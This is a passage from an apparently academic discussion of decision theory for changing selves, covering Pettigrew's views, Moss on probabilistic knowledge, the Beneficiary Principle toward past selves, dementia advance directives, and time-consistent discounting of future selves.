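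The method can also recommend experiences we know to be terrible, such as solitary confinement, because they would be discoveries too. It gives little guidance when every option is new. Aneri has never worked as a police officer or as a conservation officer, and nobody deciding whether to have children has yet been old and childless. Curiosity is a legitimate reason to choose something, and it could reasonably decide the matter for a couple whose other reasons are evenly balanced. But curiosity is then one of their values, and the ordinary formula already includes it.

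### Moss on knowledge and action

Sarah Moss defends Paul's conclusion differently. She accepts that the teacher can form credences about his future values, but denies that these credences give him a reason to act. Her argument depends on the theory in her book *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018). In a review, Easwaran explains that Moss replaces propositions, the usual objects of belief and knowledge, with probabilistic contents. On this theory, someone who has established a coin's bias can know that it is 60% likely to land heads. Her friend has the same credence because a respected expert told him so, but he doesn't know it, because on this occasion the expert made the figure up.

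Moss thinks credences taken straight from statistics often fall short of knowledge. Suppose that about 0.7% of living people will die in the next year. If you give a healthy stranger of 35 a 0.7% chance of dying, you don't know that this is his chance, because you can't rule out that the rate among people his age is quite different. The teacher has the same difficulty. He belongs to many groups, such as adoptive parents and people whose families live nearby, and any of them might differ from parents in general. Moss thinks the teacher can disregard such possibilities when little is at stake, as in choosing between Marmite and Vegemite, but not when a lot is at stake.

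She adds that only knowledge can give someone a reason to act, and that what a person may do depends on the strongest probabilistic claim they know. Suppose the teacher knows only that q is between 0.1 and 0.6. The expected utility of adopting is then between −0.36 and 1.84. A liberal rule permits any option that is best at some point in the range, so it permits either option. A conservative rule permits only an option that is best throughout the range, so it permits neither.

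Pettigrew argues that Moss's appeal to knowledge doesn't defend what is distinctive in Paul's view. A doctor might choose a treatment that cured 98% of patients in trials and seriously harmed the other 2%. She can't rule out that patients like hers respond differently, so by Moss's standard she lacks knowledge too, even though she isn't choosing for herself and nobody's values are in doubt.

He also thinks that Moss has misidentified what is wrong with the teacher's credences when they just copy the overall statistics. Someone who knows that he can't tell Craig from his twin Charlie isn't even justified in believing that the man in the supermarket is Craig. Likewise, if the teacher knows that other groups may be more relevant, he isn't justified in relying on the figures for all parents. The teacher can fix this by giving each of the other groups some credence and including them in the calculation,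 as he did with q, without having to rule them out.

Moss could reply that these improved credences still aren't knowledge, since he may have overlooked some trait that makes a difference. But by that standard, hardly anyone could act on a rain forecast when something important depended on the weather. Moss could instead treat knowledge as an ideal, but Pettigrew doubts that it is the right one. Suppose you could either come to know that rain is at least 50% likely or become justified, without knowing, in believing that it is at least 90% likely. He thinks the justified belief would be at least as good, and it is certainly more useful to someone deciding how to dress.

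With the liberal rule, the disagreement makes little practical difference. Pettigrew lets the teacher adopt any credence that his evidence justifies and then choose by it. If the same range of credences is both known and justified, Pettigrew and Moss permit the same options. The conservative rule is harder to accept, because under it the teacher acts wrongly whatever he does. Putting off the decision doesn't help, since not adopting is one of the options. Moss is right that high stakes make poor evidence more worrying, but standard decision theory can also account for this, because better evidence is worth more when a mistake would be worse.

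### How well people predict their own values

Whether people can make these estimates well is partly a question for psychologists. Bardi and colleagues' findings on police recruits and Polish migrants suggest that Aneri should expect a new job to change her values less than a new country would. They also followed psychology and business students, whose values, like the recruits', suited their choice from early on. But these studies measured how values changed and didn't test whether people predicted the changes.

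In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. In another experiment, participants would pay $129 on average for a concert in ten years' time by their current favourite band, but only $80 for a concert in the coming week by their favourite band from ten years ago.

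This research mostly compares predictions with memories, and its main weakness is that people may exaggerate how much they have changed. For personality, the researchers had data from another survey that had measured adults twice, about ten years apart, and they concluded that mistaken predictions explained at least part of the gap between remembered and predicted change. They had no such data for values. *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion* (Haas and Omura, 2022) found a larger gap among Americans than among Japanese. Americans also tended to view their past more negatively, which suggests that some of the gap comes from how people remember themselves.

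*Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), by Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, offers a simple model of the error. People correctly foresee the direction in which their tastes will change, but they underestimate how far:

predicted utility = (1 − b) × actual later utility + b × present utility

Here b measures the bias, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for someone who expects no change. The economists cite an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Some would receive it in the late afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry. In this group, 78% of those who chose while hungry picked something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang later found the bias in real purchases, in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007). People who ordered winter clothing on a day that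 was 30°F colder were about 4% more likely to return it. Hunger and cold are temporary, so we can't infer from these results how large b is for lasting changes in values.

Even a moderate bias could change Aneri's decision. She now rates police work at 3 and would rate it at 10 as an officer, so she will predict a rating of 10 − 7b. If she gives her present and later selves equal weight, she will value police work at 6.5 − 3.5b and conservation work at 5. She will therefore choose conservation work if b is more than 3/7, or about 0.43. With an accurate forecast and the same weights, she would choose police work. She could thus sincerely give her later self an equal say and still make the same choice as she would on her present values alone.

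Other people's reports may correct some of this error. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert and colleagues asked students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Their predictions were more accurate when they knew only how much another student had enjoyed dating the same person than when they had information about that person. A second experiment found a similar result for predicted reactions to a peer's evaluation. Participants nevertheless believed that information about the event itself would help them more. The experiments had only 25 and 88 participants and involved brief events, so they are weak evidence about careers or children, but they do count against Paul's preference for imagining the experience oneself. Aneri would probably learn more from talking to police officers than from imagining herself as one, as long as she also asked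 some who had left the force, since those who stayed are likely to be the ones it suited.

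## Do past selves' goals create obligations?

Aneri has to estimate what her later selves will value, but she can usually remember what her earlier selves valued. It's less clear whether she has any reason to act on those earlier values. From the age of seven until he was twenty-four, Parfit wanted most of all to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. He then lost the desire, without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile, and asked whether he still had a reason to write poems. The philosopher R. M. Hare similarly asked whether his boyhood wish to drive railway engines should have counted for anything if someone had offered him a job as an engine driver when he was about to start a doctorate in Greek literature.

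### The claim that past values count for nothing

Richard Brandt, a utilitarian philosopher, thought not. In 1992 he wrote that we would find it strange if someone choosing for himself went partly by what he had wanted ten years earlier. He used this oddity against versions of utilitarianism that tell us to satisfy people's desires. Pettigrew turns Brandt's remark into a claim about weights, which he calls the Irrelevance of Past Values. If p is the present time, the weights in the aggregate utility rule must satisfy

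αₛ,ᵢ = 0 whenever i is earlier than p

This claim is very strong because it covers every past self in every decision. Blandine, who gave up music for physics, would have to choose between the band and the physics course exactly as if she had wanted to be a physicist since childhood, or had changed her mind every month. She could use her past values only as evidence of what she will value later. To refute the claim, Pettigrew needs just one decision, not necessarily Parfit's or Hare's, in which a person may reasonably give a little weight to one past self.

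Hare's example makes the claim look more plausible than it is, because the boy's desire was probably conditional on his still having it later, like that of the diner who wanted dessert only if he still wanted it when it came. Parfit points out that many desires for things we expect to enjoy are like this. Even a person who cares about all her past desires can ignore such a desire once it has gone.

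Other desires don't depend on our continuing to have them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him her ambitions, and strongly wanting her to succeed. He knows that he will never see her again and that the desire will fade, but he wants her to succeed even after he stops caring. He also imagines spending fifty years working to save Venice and paying into a fund to preserve it. Throughout that time, his two strongest desires are for Venice to survive and to be one of the people who saved it. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring about Venice. Does he still have a reason to pay into the fund?

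This is awkward for the theory that we should try to fulfil all the desires of our whole lives, whenever we have them. If the man has only a few years left, his desires from those fifty years may outweigh all his present and future ones, and the theory would then imply that it's irrational for him to stop paying. A defender could avoid this by saying that past desires don't count, but she would then have to explain why future desires count in full, since he doesn't have those now either.

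She could also reply that people may ignore desires they lost by changing their minds about what is worth wanting. Parfit finds this plausible, except when we regard the change as a corruption. But the reply doesn't cover his own wish to be a poet, which he lost without changing his judgment of poetry. It also gives her no reason to treat future desires differently, because if people may ignore desires that rest on ideals they have abandoned, they may surely ignore desires that will rest on ideals they now reject.

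In 2003, Bykvist considered the same problem for preference utilitarians, who think the basic moral goal is for people to get what they want. It seems unreasonable to satisfy every past desire, especially those that people have since replaced. But utilitarians are supposed to be impartial between times, so they can't easily exclude a desire just because it is past. Bykvist argued that they can avoid the problem without excluding desires for that reason. One possible approach is to use a test that applies to desires at any time, such as setting aside those that fail their own condition. This test also excludes the diner's present desire for dessert if that desire will be gone by the time dessert comes. But it can't exclude the desire to save Venice, so a utilitarian would need another test for that. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen is less hopeful and argues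 that every position a preference utilitarian might reasonably take on past preferences creates new problems.

Philosophers also disagree about whether fulfilling a lost desire does the person any good. Bruckner argues in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* that it does. *Past Desires and Well-being*, a University of Oxford talk, argued that anyone who identifies well-being with fulfilled desires has to deny that it does, even when the lost desire was unconditional. Pettigrew can avoid some of this dispute because his rule does not require equal weights. He can let Parfit give up poetry, as long as he can show that a past self's weight may sometimes be more than zero.

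### Two people who ask for a priest

Brandt discussed a possible counterexample that he credited to Parfit and James Griffin. In Pettigrew's version, Bill has been an atheist all his adult life. He has valued finding meaning without a creator and facing death with dignity, without the comfort of believing in an afterlife. A few minutes before he dies, he is terrified, his life seems meaningless, and he wants a priest. If his past values count for nothing, he should call one, because he won't live long enough to change his mind again, so his present and future selves all want it. Many people find this conclusion hard to accept.

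Brandt answered that we could ignore Bill's new desire because it isn't "ideal". Pettigrew objects that if we also ignore Bill's old desires because they are past, all his selves have a weight of zero. Bill then has no values to choose by and may do whatever he likes, but Brandt wanted to say that he shouldn't call the priest.

Brandt could answer that objection. In an earlier book, he had called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. He could therefore replace Bill's present desire with the one Bill would have now if he were calm and thinking clearly, and still give no weight to Bill's past selves. This answer works only if a calm Bill would refuse the priest, and our best evidence for that is what Bill thought earlier in his life. Brandt could use that evidence, since he never objected to treating past values as evidence.

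Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion by treating the case as temptation, in which a person acts against values that haven't changed. Bill still values integrity more than comfort, but terror interferes with the usual connection between his values and actions. Pettigrew compares him to someone who is afraid of flying and takes a long journey overland instead. She may think a crash is very unlikely, but she acts as if it were much more likely. If Bill is like this, calling the priest would conflict with his current values, so we don't need his past values to explain why he shouldn't call.

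If temptation is instead a brief change of preferences, as many economists hold, then Bill's values have changed, and we can object to his calling the priest only if we give his past selves some weight. Pettigrew replies that this view leaves out the conflict a tempted person feels. Someone whose preferences had simply switched would reach for the chocolate without hesitation.

He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who visits the Vatican for its art. Michelangelo's *Pietà* moves her deeply, she goes back to it every day, and by the end of the trip she believes in God. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident, and in hospital she asks for a priest. Most of us would think her request permissible. Her atheist past could be as long as Bill's, so if we objected to his request because of the weight of his past selves, we should object similarly to hers. Our objection to Bill's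 request seems to come instead from a suspicion that he doesn't really mean it.

The comparison is imperfect because Brenda came to her belief calmly and had a few days to live with it. Some people are sincerely converted by fear, and a man with minutes left can't wait to see whether his new values last. If Bill felt no inner conflict and asked for the priest with relief, Pettigrew's account of temptation would give us no reason to think he was betraying his values. We might still feel uneasy, and that would be some evidence that past values matter.

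### Sacrifices that past selves made

Pettigrew's own argument begins with a case involving two people. Roshni is deciding whether to go to university, and her grandmother has just died. Her grandmother worked long hours at hard manual jobs to put Roshni's mother through school, and later gave up much of her painting, walking and reading to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. Roshni knows her grandmother wanted her to go to university, though she never said so. Roshni herself leans only slightly against going, and her grandmother's wish is enough to make her go. If she explained this to new friends on her first day, they wouldn't say she should have ignored the wish because it was in the past.

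Roshni's reasoning assumes that it's reasonable to want to do good to someone who made sacrifices for you, and that you can do good to someone who has died. The second assumption is more controversial. Pettigrew thinks that we benefit people by bringing the world closer to what they value, provided it was permissible for them to value it. If I give money to your favourite charity on your behalf, I benefit you even if you never find out. So Roshni can benefit her grandmother, although her grandmother will never feel any pleasure from it.

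Blandine's past selves also made sacrifices. They stayed in to practise and study when they would rather have been with their friends, and without that work she wouldn't have been offered a place to study physics. Her values changed only two weeks ago, and her past selves would have been distraught to learn of it. Pettigrew thinks she may give their values some weight, just as Roshni may give weight to her grandmother's. If so, the Irrelevance of Past Values is false.

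This explains why Hare's example seems so one-sided. A small boy who wants to drive engines has usually given up nothing for it. We would feel differently about a young man who had spent his evenings and savings learning to drive them, then lost interest two weeks before he was offered the job.

Pettigrew's argument for permission won't persuade someone who believes in acting on present values alone. Such a person can agree that Roshni did nothing wrong, since Roshni's gratitude to her grandmother is one of her present values. Likewise, if Blandine feels grateful to her younger self, who stayed in to practise, her present utility function gives her a reason to join the band. Neither case requires past selves to have weight of their own. The two views disagree only if Blandine feels no gratitude. On the rule of present values, she can then ignore her past without making a mistake, so Pettigrew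 needs to show that she would be neglecting something she owes.

### The Beneficiary Principle

According to Pettigrew's Beneficiary Principle, if a person's past selves made sacrifices of certain kinds and her present self has justly benefited from them, her present self has an obligation to give those past selves' preferences a certain amount of weight. Pettigrew first defends a parallel principle that applies between people.

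Pettigrew's principle resembles those that H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls used to explain why people should pay taxes for services they never asked for. On their view, people who restrict their freedom for a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from others who benefit. Pettigrew instead asks beneficiaries to give weight to what the contributors want, which may not be a similar sacrifice. For example, people who pay taxes may not want the poorest to pay them too. He also doesn't require a joint enterprise with rules. When a few people harm their careers by speaking out against harassment, those who benefit can owe them something, even if nobody organised the protest.

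The principle applies only when the benefit is just, however. Suppose parents take second jobs to send their daughter to an expensive school, and she gets ahead because a class-ridden society favours her accent and contacts. Pettigrew thinks she has no obligation under the principle to give her parents' preferences weight.

Robert Nozick's objection to Rawls also applies here. You can't throw a book into someone's house and then demand payment, even if they enjoy it. Pettigrew replies that Nozick was mainly objecting to the use of force to collect the debt, and that many real obligations aren't enforceable. Nozick's own theory also lets people create obligations for others without their consent, since anyone who legitimately claims a piece of land obliges everyone else to keep off it.

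Pettigrew sees that this doesn't fully answer the objection. Most of the duties we have without agreeing to them, such as rescuing a drowning child, require things we ought to want anyway. But the Beneficiary Principle can require Blandine to give weight to a preference for music even though she has no duty to share that preference. He therefore imagines a group of people trapped in a situation where they take turns being the only one who can make decisions. Whoever is in charge surely has to consider what the others want, whether or not she ought to want it too.

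But, as Pettigrew points out, this obligation comes from the difference in power, not from sacrifices. If the example supports obligations to any past selves, it supports obligations to all of them, because none of them can make decisions any more. Hare's small boy would then have a claim on the classical scholar after all. The example is a better argument for considering future selves, who will have to live with the decision.

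### How much a person would owe

The principle doesn't specify how much weight past selves should get. Pettigrew separates the strength of the obligation, meaning how bad it would be to ignore it, from the minimum weight the person must give past selves.

- Someone who sought the benefit has a stronger obligation than someone who merely kept it when she could have given it up, and the obligation is weakest for someone who could do neither. The minimum weight is the same in all three cases.
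- A greater sacrifice increases both the strength of the obligation and the minimum weight. You owe more to a benefactor who remortgaged her house to pay your tuition than to a billionaire who barely noticed the cost.
- The size of the benefit is harder to judge. If two strangers spend an afternoon looking for your lost son, you don't owe more to the one who happens to find him. But it also seems wrong that you could owe a great deal for a tiny benefit because it took someone enormous effort.

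Roshni and Blandine couldn't refuse the benefits they received and can't give them back, which weakens their obligations. Roshni's obligation is still moderately strong because her grandmother gave up so much, while Blandine's past selves gave up less. Pettigrew thinks both are obliged to give some weight to the people, or selves, who helped them.

Whether this changes what they should do depends on how close the decision is. Suppose Roshni rates going to university at 5 and not going at 5.2, and her grandmother would have rated them at 9 and 2 on the same scale. If the grandmother's weight is w, going is worth 5 + 4w and not going is worth 5.2 − 3.2w, so Roshni should go if w is greater than 1/36, or about 0.03. Suppose Blandine's past selves rate the band at 9 and physics at 3, while her present and later selves rate them at 2 and 8. If her past selves have a combined weight of w, the band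 is worth 2 + 7w and physics is worth 8 − 5w, so she should join the band only if w is greater than 1/2. If she were obliged to give her past selves a tenth of the weight, or even a third, she could still study physics.

### Sacrifices and investments

If sacrifices create obligations, people could use them to manipulate others. Pettigrew calls this moral blackmail, and his examples include people who do favours and listen to someone's troubles to make her feel she owes them a romantic relationship. He answers that these people have made an investment rather than a sacrifice, like a company that trains a new employee and hopes to profit from her skills. On his definition, an action counts as a sacrifice only if the person doesn't expect compensation and wouldn't receive any even if everything they intended came about. The second condition excludes favours done to create an obligation by someone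 too pessimistic to expect anything in return.

This deals with the blackmailer, but it also makes the principle much narrower. Pettigrew accepts that if Roshni's grandmother taught her intending her to go to university, the teaching wasn't a sacrifice, and the principle gives Roshni no obligation. It was a sacrifice only if her grandmother wanted her to have the choice. This is surprising, because a grandmother who worked for years so that Roshni would go to university hardly seems like a blackmailer.

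Blandine's case is harder still. Pettigrew first describes her as staying in to practise because music is her life's project. If her past selves practised so that she would succeed as a musician, their investment failed. To apply the principle, he has to suppose instead that they worked to put her in a strong position to choose for herself. But then it's hard to see why she should give special weight to their preference for music, since she would also be choosing for herself if she chose physics.

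Pettigrew could weaken his definition so that a sacrifice becomes an investment only if the compensation is for one's own benefit. The grandmother would then have made a sacrifice whichever way she hoped Roshni would choose, while the man who does favours in the hope of a relationship would not. But this definition would be difficult to apply to the younger Blandine, because her project was her own career, and part of the dispute is whether the later musician would have been herself or someone else.

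### A value abandoned and a value left behind

Roshni's grandmother died still wanting her to go to university, whereas Blandine herself gave up her love of music. This difference seems to matter, because Blandine seems entitled to drop her own project.

Pettigrew replies that the difference disappears if we think of Blandine as a group of selves. Like the grandmother, the selves who practised kept their values until they ceased to exist, and a different self now has different values. He adds that we do talk this way about people whose values change deeply, as when someone says "I was a different person then."

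He also suspects that people who see a difference assume there is one correct measure of value. If Blandine's values were estimates of such a measure, she would already have taken her earlier estimates into account, so they would add nothing. The estimates of a grandmother like Roshni's might still be new to her. Pettigrew rejects this objectivist view, and thinks the role of sacrifice counts further against it. The grandmother's opinion of education is equally good evidence whether or not she gave anything up for Roshni, but her wishes seem to matter more if she did. An objectivist can easily reply, however, that repaying people who made sacrifices for us may itself be objectively worth doing.

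The appeal to a group of selves oddly implies that Blandine would be more firmly bound to the teenager she used to be than to a living friend who had done as much for her. The friend could release her, but her past selves are no longer there to do so, which puts her in the same position as the Russian nobleman's wife. If she instead owed something to herself as a single lasting person, she could presumably release herself, and we might wonder whether it was ever an obligation.

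Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from comparing past selves with the dead. In *What We Owe Past Selves*, Munch starts from the idea that we should respect the privacy of the dead, and argues that we should sometimes respect the privacy of our own past selves too. If it would be wrong to publish a dead girl's diary against her wishes, it might be wrong for a woman to publish the diary she kept as a girl. One could also reason from past selves to the dead. If we have no reason to fulfil our own desires once we stop caring about them, perhaps nothing that happens after death matters to anyone's desires. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper argues that this reasoning relies on an equivocation and that Parfit isn't committed to it, but also has doubts about Parfit's case for ignoring desires we no longer care about.

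### Is this just honouring sunk costs?

An economist might say that Blandine is about to commit the sunk cost fallacy, because she can't get back the evenings she spent practising and so they should have no bearing on what she does now. Kauppinen, in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, gives the example of someone who has paid $120 for a concert and is then offered a free ticket for a band she would much rather see on the same night. She can't resell the first ticket. If she goes to the first concert to avoid wasting the money, she misses the one she would enjoy more and still doesn't get her $120 back.

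Pettigrew's argument is about repaying someone, not recovering a cost. If a friend had gone without holidays to buy Blandine the ticket, she could reasonably use it for his sake, even though the money still couldn't be recovered. But this reasoning applies to Blandine only if her past selves are sufficiently like a friend, because if there is just one Blandine, she paid for the ticket herself and has no one else to repay.

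Kauppinen thinks that Blandine is, so to speak, just one person, and that the past can still matter to her. On this account, a past investment is a sunk cost only if nothing the person can do now or later would noticeably change how valuable it was for her. Although we can't change past events, we can change what they contributed to. Jerry, a young lawyer who has recovered from addiction, has job offers from two charities. He would do as much good and be as happy at either, but one of them works with young people who have drug problems. If he takes that job, the worst years of his life will have taught him something he can use. In another case, Kathy, a scientist, has spent nine years on a successful campaign against a company's cattle feed. The company now offers her a splendid laboratory, but if she accepts, the company will quickly undo what she achieved. Even apart from the harm to the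 cattle, she has a reason not to turn her own work into a failure.

This view has different implications for Blandine than the Beneficiary Principle does. Kauppinen cares whether past efforts contribute to something worthwhile, even if the person wasn't aiming at it. Jerry, for example, didn't drink in order to become a better youth worker. Blandine's years of study have already helped her get into university, and she might use her knowledge of music in the physics of sound. That would make her past better for her, although her past selves still wouldn't get to be in a band. The theory relies on some aims being objectively better than others, so Pettigrew could accept it only in part. It also leaves open how much a better past is worth. Jerry's case shows only that the past can break a tie, because his two jobs were otherwise equally good.

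Dorsey (2018), in *Prudence and Past Selves*, defends a view closer to Pettigrew's. As Kauppinen sets out the argument, if I start to knit a sweater, I expect my future self to recognise my work and help make it a success. But I am also the future self of someone who started projects, and if I ignore them, I'm like a person who expects others to return her favours but never returns theirs. Kauppinen replies that if these selves are distinct, I may be unfair to my earlier self, but I'm not being imprudent, because a debt to her is not a debt to my present self. If they are all me, I don't need an argument from fairness to care about my own life.

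Pettigrew can accept the charge of unfairness, since he thinks the few limits on a person's weights are closer to moral requirements than to rational ones. But Kauppinen also doubts that selves that exist only for a moment could have duties to one another. Pettigrew would do better to treat a self as lasting for months or years, as Blandine's musical self did, but he would then need a way to tell when one self ends and the next begins.

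### Advance directives in dementia

People who expect to lose the ability to decide for themselves can write an advance directive to tell others how to treat them when that happens. In most of the cases above, a person chooses whether to give weight to her past goals, but here her carers have to choose, and she may be asking them for the opposite of what she wrote.

The best-known debate concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin supposed that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. He distinguished her experiential interests, such as the pleasure she takes in each day, from her critical interests, which concern what makes her life good as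 a whole. In his view, people have a right to make their own decisions because this lets them shape their lives according to their convictions. He argued that because Margo can no longer do this, respecting her autonomy means following the decision she made when she could. He allowed that there might be other good reasons to treat her, but said treating her would violate her autonomy.

Rebecca Dresser, a scholar of law and medical ethics, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives an overall shape. People who sign directives may know little about dementia, and they can't revise their decision once they learn what it's like. Dresser thought that when a patient like Margo clearly enjoys her life, the law has good reason to protect the interests she has now.

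In *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) takes a view closer to Dresser's. He compares a person to a university department whose members take turns as its head. Each head may favour her own projects a little, but must also consider her colleagues. On this view, the self who wrote the directive and the later self are members of the same group, so the earlier one isn't the real person whom the later one betrays or forgets. Dworkin could answer that the earlier self has authority because she was able to plan a life, not because of her membership. But he would have to explain why losing that ability should deprive someone of a say in whether to go on living.

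Pettigrew separates the patient's beliefs from her desires. Dementia may make her beliefs about the consequences of her choices less reliable, but he sees less reason to think that it makes her desires illegitimate. For twenty years he has helped run an evening club for adults with cognitive disabilities. Carers there help people find ways to get what they want, and aren't tempted to replace those desires with others. Nobody compares the members with an earlier self who had no disability. But we may dismiss a dementia patient's love of colouring pictures because she used to be a lawyer who visited galleries. Pettigrew suggests that she may have learned to pay proper attention to pleasures she was too busy to notice as a lawyer.

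He allows that past selves may have a claim in some cases. Suppose a woman wrote a will leaving everything to her family, and now wants to leave it to a charity that a carer told her about. Her earlier selves made sacrifices to build the estate, so perhaps she owes it to them to give their wishes some weight. Under his stricter definition, though, this would depend on why they saved. If they saved so that their children would inherit, they were investing in an outcome of their own, and the principle wouldn't apply.

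The Beneficiary Principle applies even less well to a lifelong vegetarian who directed her carers never to give her meat and now asks for ham. Pettigrew says it isn't obvious that her earlier self-denial creates an obligation. She gave up meat for the sake of animals, and her later self gained nothing from it, so the principle gives her carers no reason to refuse.

They may still have a reason to pause before serving it. She may have forgotten that ham comes from pigs, in which case her values may not have changed. A carer could find out by gently reminding her. If the reminder upsets her, the directive and her present values agree, and the carer should offer her something else. If she understands and still wants the ham, her values have changed, as Brenda's did. The carer would then need a reason to refuse her other than her past sacrifices.

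## Should the values of distant future selves count for less?

A woman who writes an advance directive at fifty may be choosing for the self she will be at eighty. Most people think less about such a distant self than about the person they will be next month. Pettigrew's rule also allows them to give the distant self's values less weight, but they need a reason for doing so.

Economists usually study how people discount future goods, as when someone would rather have one block of chocolate today than two next week. Discounting a future self's values instead means giving her opinion less weight, whatever the opinion is about. Suppose that at sixty Aneri will wish she had spent her twenties travelling. The travel would happen soon, so discounting future goods hardly affects its value, but the self who wants it is decades away. By contrast, her present self may care a great deal about being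 comfortable in old age, which is a distant good that a near self values.

People could give a later self less weight because she is far in the future, because they can't be sure she will exist or what she will want, because she will share few of their memories and character traits, or because her values will differ from theirs. These reasons usually apply together, but they don't justify the same weights.

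### Distance and uncertainty

Distance in time alone is hard to defend as a reason to give a future self's values less weight. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates likens preferring a nearer pleasure to thinking that things are smaller when they are further off. Pettigrew compares the preference to wanting the £10 note in someone's right hand more than the one in their left. Parfit (1984) observed in *Rationality and Time* that even most people who reject the self-interest theory agree with it that we shouldn't care less about our further future simply because it is further off. But it is hard to say which ways of caring about time are rational. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, calls it surprisingly challenging to justify the distinctions common sense makes.

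Uncertainty is a better reason, but it explains only some of our impatience. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, points out that someone may prefer $100 today to $100 in a year because she could invest it, expects to be richer by then, or might die first. None of these reasons explains why she would prefer an earlier pleasure to an equal later one that she was certain to enjoy. In Pettigrew's chocolate example, each extra block is worth as much as the last. If the person preferred one block today to two in a week only because she might die first, she would have to think she had at least an even chance of dying within the week.

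Pettigrew's rule already accounts for this kind of uncertainty. Suppose Aneri has an 80% chance of living to ninety. The states in which she dies earlier don't contain a ninety-year-old self, so that self's utilities enter the calculation only in states with a total credence of 0.8. If Aneri also lowered the self's weight because it might never exist, she would be counting the same risk twice. She would also be double counting if she lowered the weight because she doesn't know what she will want at ninety, since different states already contain different utilities for that self.

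### Parfit's argument from connectedness

Parfit thought that it could be reasonable to care less about a distant self because distant selves are usually less connected to us. If I see a red car in the morning and remember it in the afternoon, the memory directly links my morning and afternoon selves. Keeping a belief, carrying out an intention and retaining a trait also link selves over time. Two selves are more connected the more of these links they have, though we might give some kinds of link more weight than others.

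Parfit distinguished connectedness from continuity, which holds between two selves if a chain of strongly connected selves joins them. He suggested that two selves are strongly connected if they have at least half as many psychological links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. A woman of eighty may be only weakly connected to herself at seven, but she is continuous with that child because on each day in between she was strongly connected to herself the day before.

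His argument in *Reasons and Persons*, which Ahmed quotes, runs roughly as follows:

1. I have special reason to care about my future self because we are psychologically connected and continuous.
2. If one of my grounds for caring holds to a lesser degree, it can be rational for me to care less.
3. Connectedness is nearly always weaker over longer periods.
4. I can therefore rationally care less about my further future.

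The first premise depends on the reductionist view of personal identity, on which being the same person over time consists in other facts, such as these links. Parfit (1982) argued in *Personal Identity and Rationality* that "Classical Prudence", which requires equal concern for all of one's future, is indefensible on the true view of identity. Anyone who thinks that identity is a deeper fact can reject this argument, as they can Parfit's argument about who and when.

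The second premise is plausible for many relationships. Pettigrew would rather his closest friend got to ride her favourite rollercoaster than a stranger got to ride theirs, and he thinks we can favour our nearer selves for the same reason. But concern doesn't always weaken when the reasons for it do. A daughter may love her father because of the years they spent together, and love him no less as she forgets those years. Someone could also hold that continuity alone is enough for full concern. The premise is only that it *can* be rational to care less, so the argument supports a permission to discount, not a requirement.

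The third premise allows exceptions. Someone who expects a month of delirium after an operation may be more connected to her self a year from now than to her self next week. By Parfit's argument, she could then care more about the later self.

Parfit's argument concerns how a future self will fare. Pettigrew can extend it to what that self values because he thinks we benefit people by bringing the world closer to what they value. So if I may care less about benefiting a distant self, I may also give less weight to her utilities.

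Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, argues instead that a self's place in time has no effect on its moral worth, and that the present self has more power only because it comes first. She concludes that the present self has a duty to protect whatever a later self would need to pursue any values at all, such as health, education and an income. A young athlete may devote herself to her sport, for example, but she should also get an education that would let her do something else. One could accept this duty and still give distant selves a low weight in other decisions. Parfit himself thought that great imprudence could be morally wrong even if it wasn't irrational.

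### Discount functions and time consistency

A discount function, D, weights each self by its distance in years from the self who is choosing. The present self gets D(0), which we set at 1, and the self n years away gets D(n). Pettigrew's rule needs weights that add up to 1, so we divide each of these figures by their total. This doesn't affect the comparisons below, because the same selves exist whichever option the person chooses.

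Suppose a woman weights the values of her selves at 1, 0.5 and 0.4 for distances of 0, 1 and 2 years. She can arrange a benefit that her self at time 1 would value at 10, or one that her self at time 2 would value at 13. None of her other selves cares which she chooses.

| When she compares them | Benefit at time 1 | Benefit at time 2 | Preferred benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.4 × 13 = 5.2 | At time 2 |
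| Time 1 | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 | At time 1 |

Her preference reverses although she has learned nothing and each self values its own benefit as before. At time 0, she gave the self at time 2 four fifths as much weight as the self at time 1, but at time 1 she gives it only half as much.

To be time consistent, she has to keep the ratio between any two later selves' weights the same as they get closer. If she uses the same discount function every year, this means that

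D(n + 1) / D(n) = D(1) / D(0) for every n

Since D(0) is 1, each extra year must multiply the weight by D(1). If we call that number β, then D(n) = βⁿ. These exponential functions are the only time-consistent ones. If β is 0.8, for example, then at time 0 she prefers the benefit at time 2 by 8.32 to 8, and at time 1 she prefers it by 10.4 to 10. Equal weights are the special case in which β is 1. Someone who discounts future goods only because she has the same small chance of dying each year is also time consistent, since her chance of surviving n years is an exponential function of n.

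A trader can profit from anyone whose preferences reverse. Suppose the woman with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.4 is due to get the benefit at time 1. At time 0, the trader offers her the benefit at time 2 instead, for a fee worth 0.1 to her. She accepts because she values the swap at 0.2. At time 1, he offers to reverse the swap for another fee worth 0.1, and she accepts because she now values the reversal at 3.5. She ends up with her original benefit, having paid two fees.

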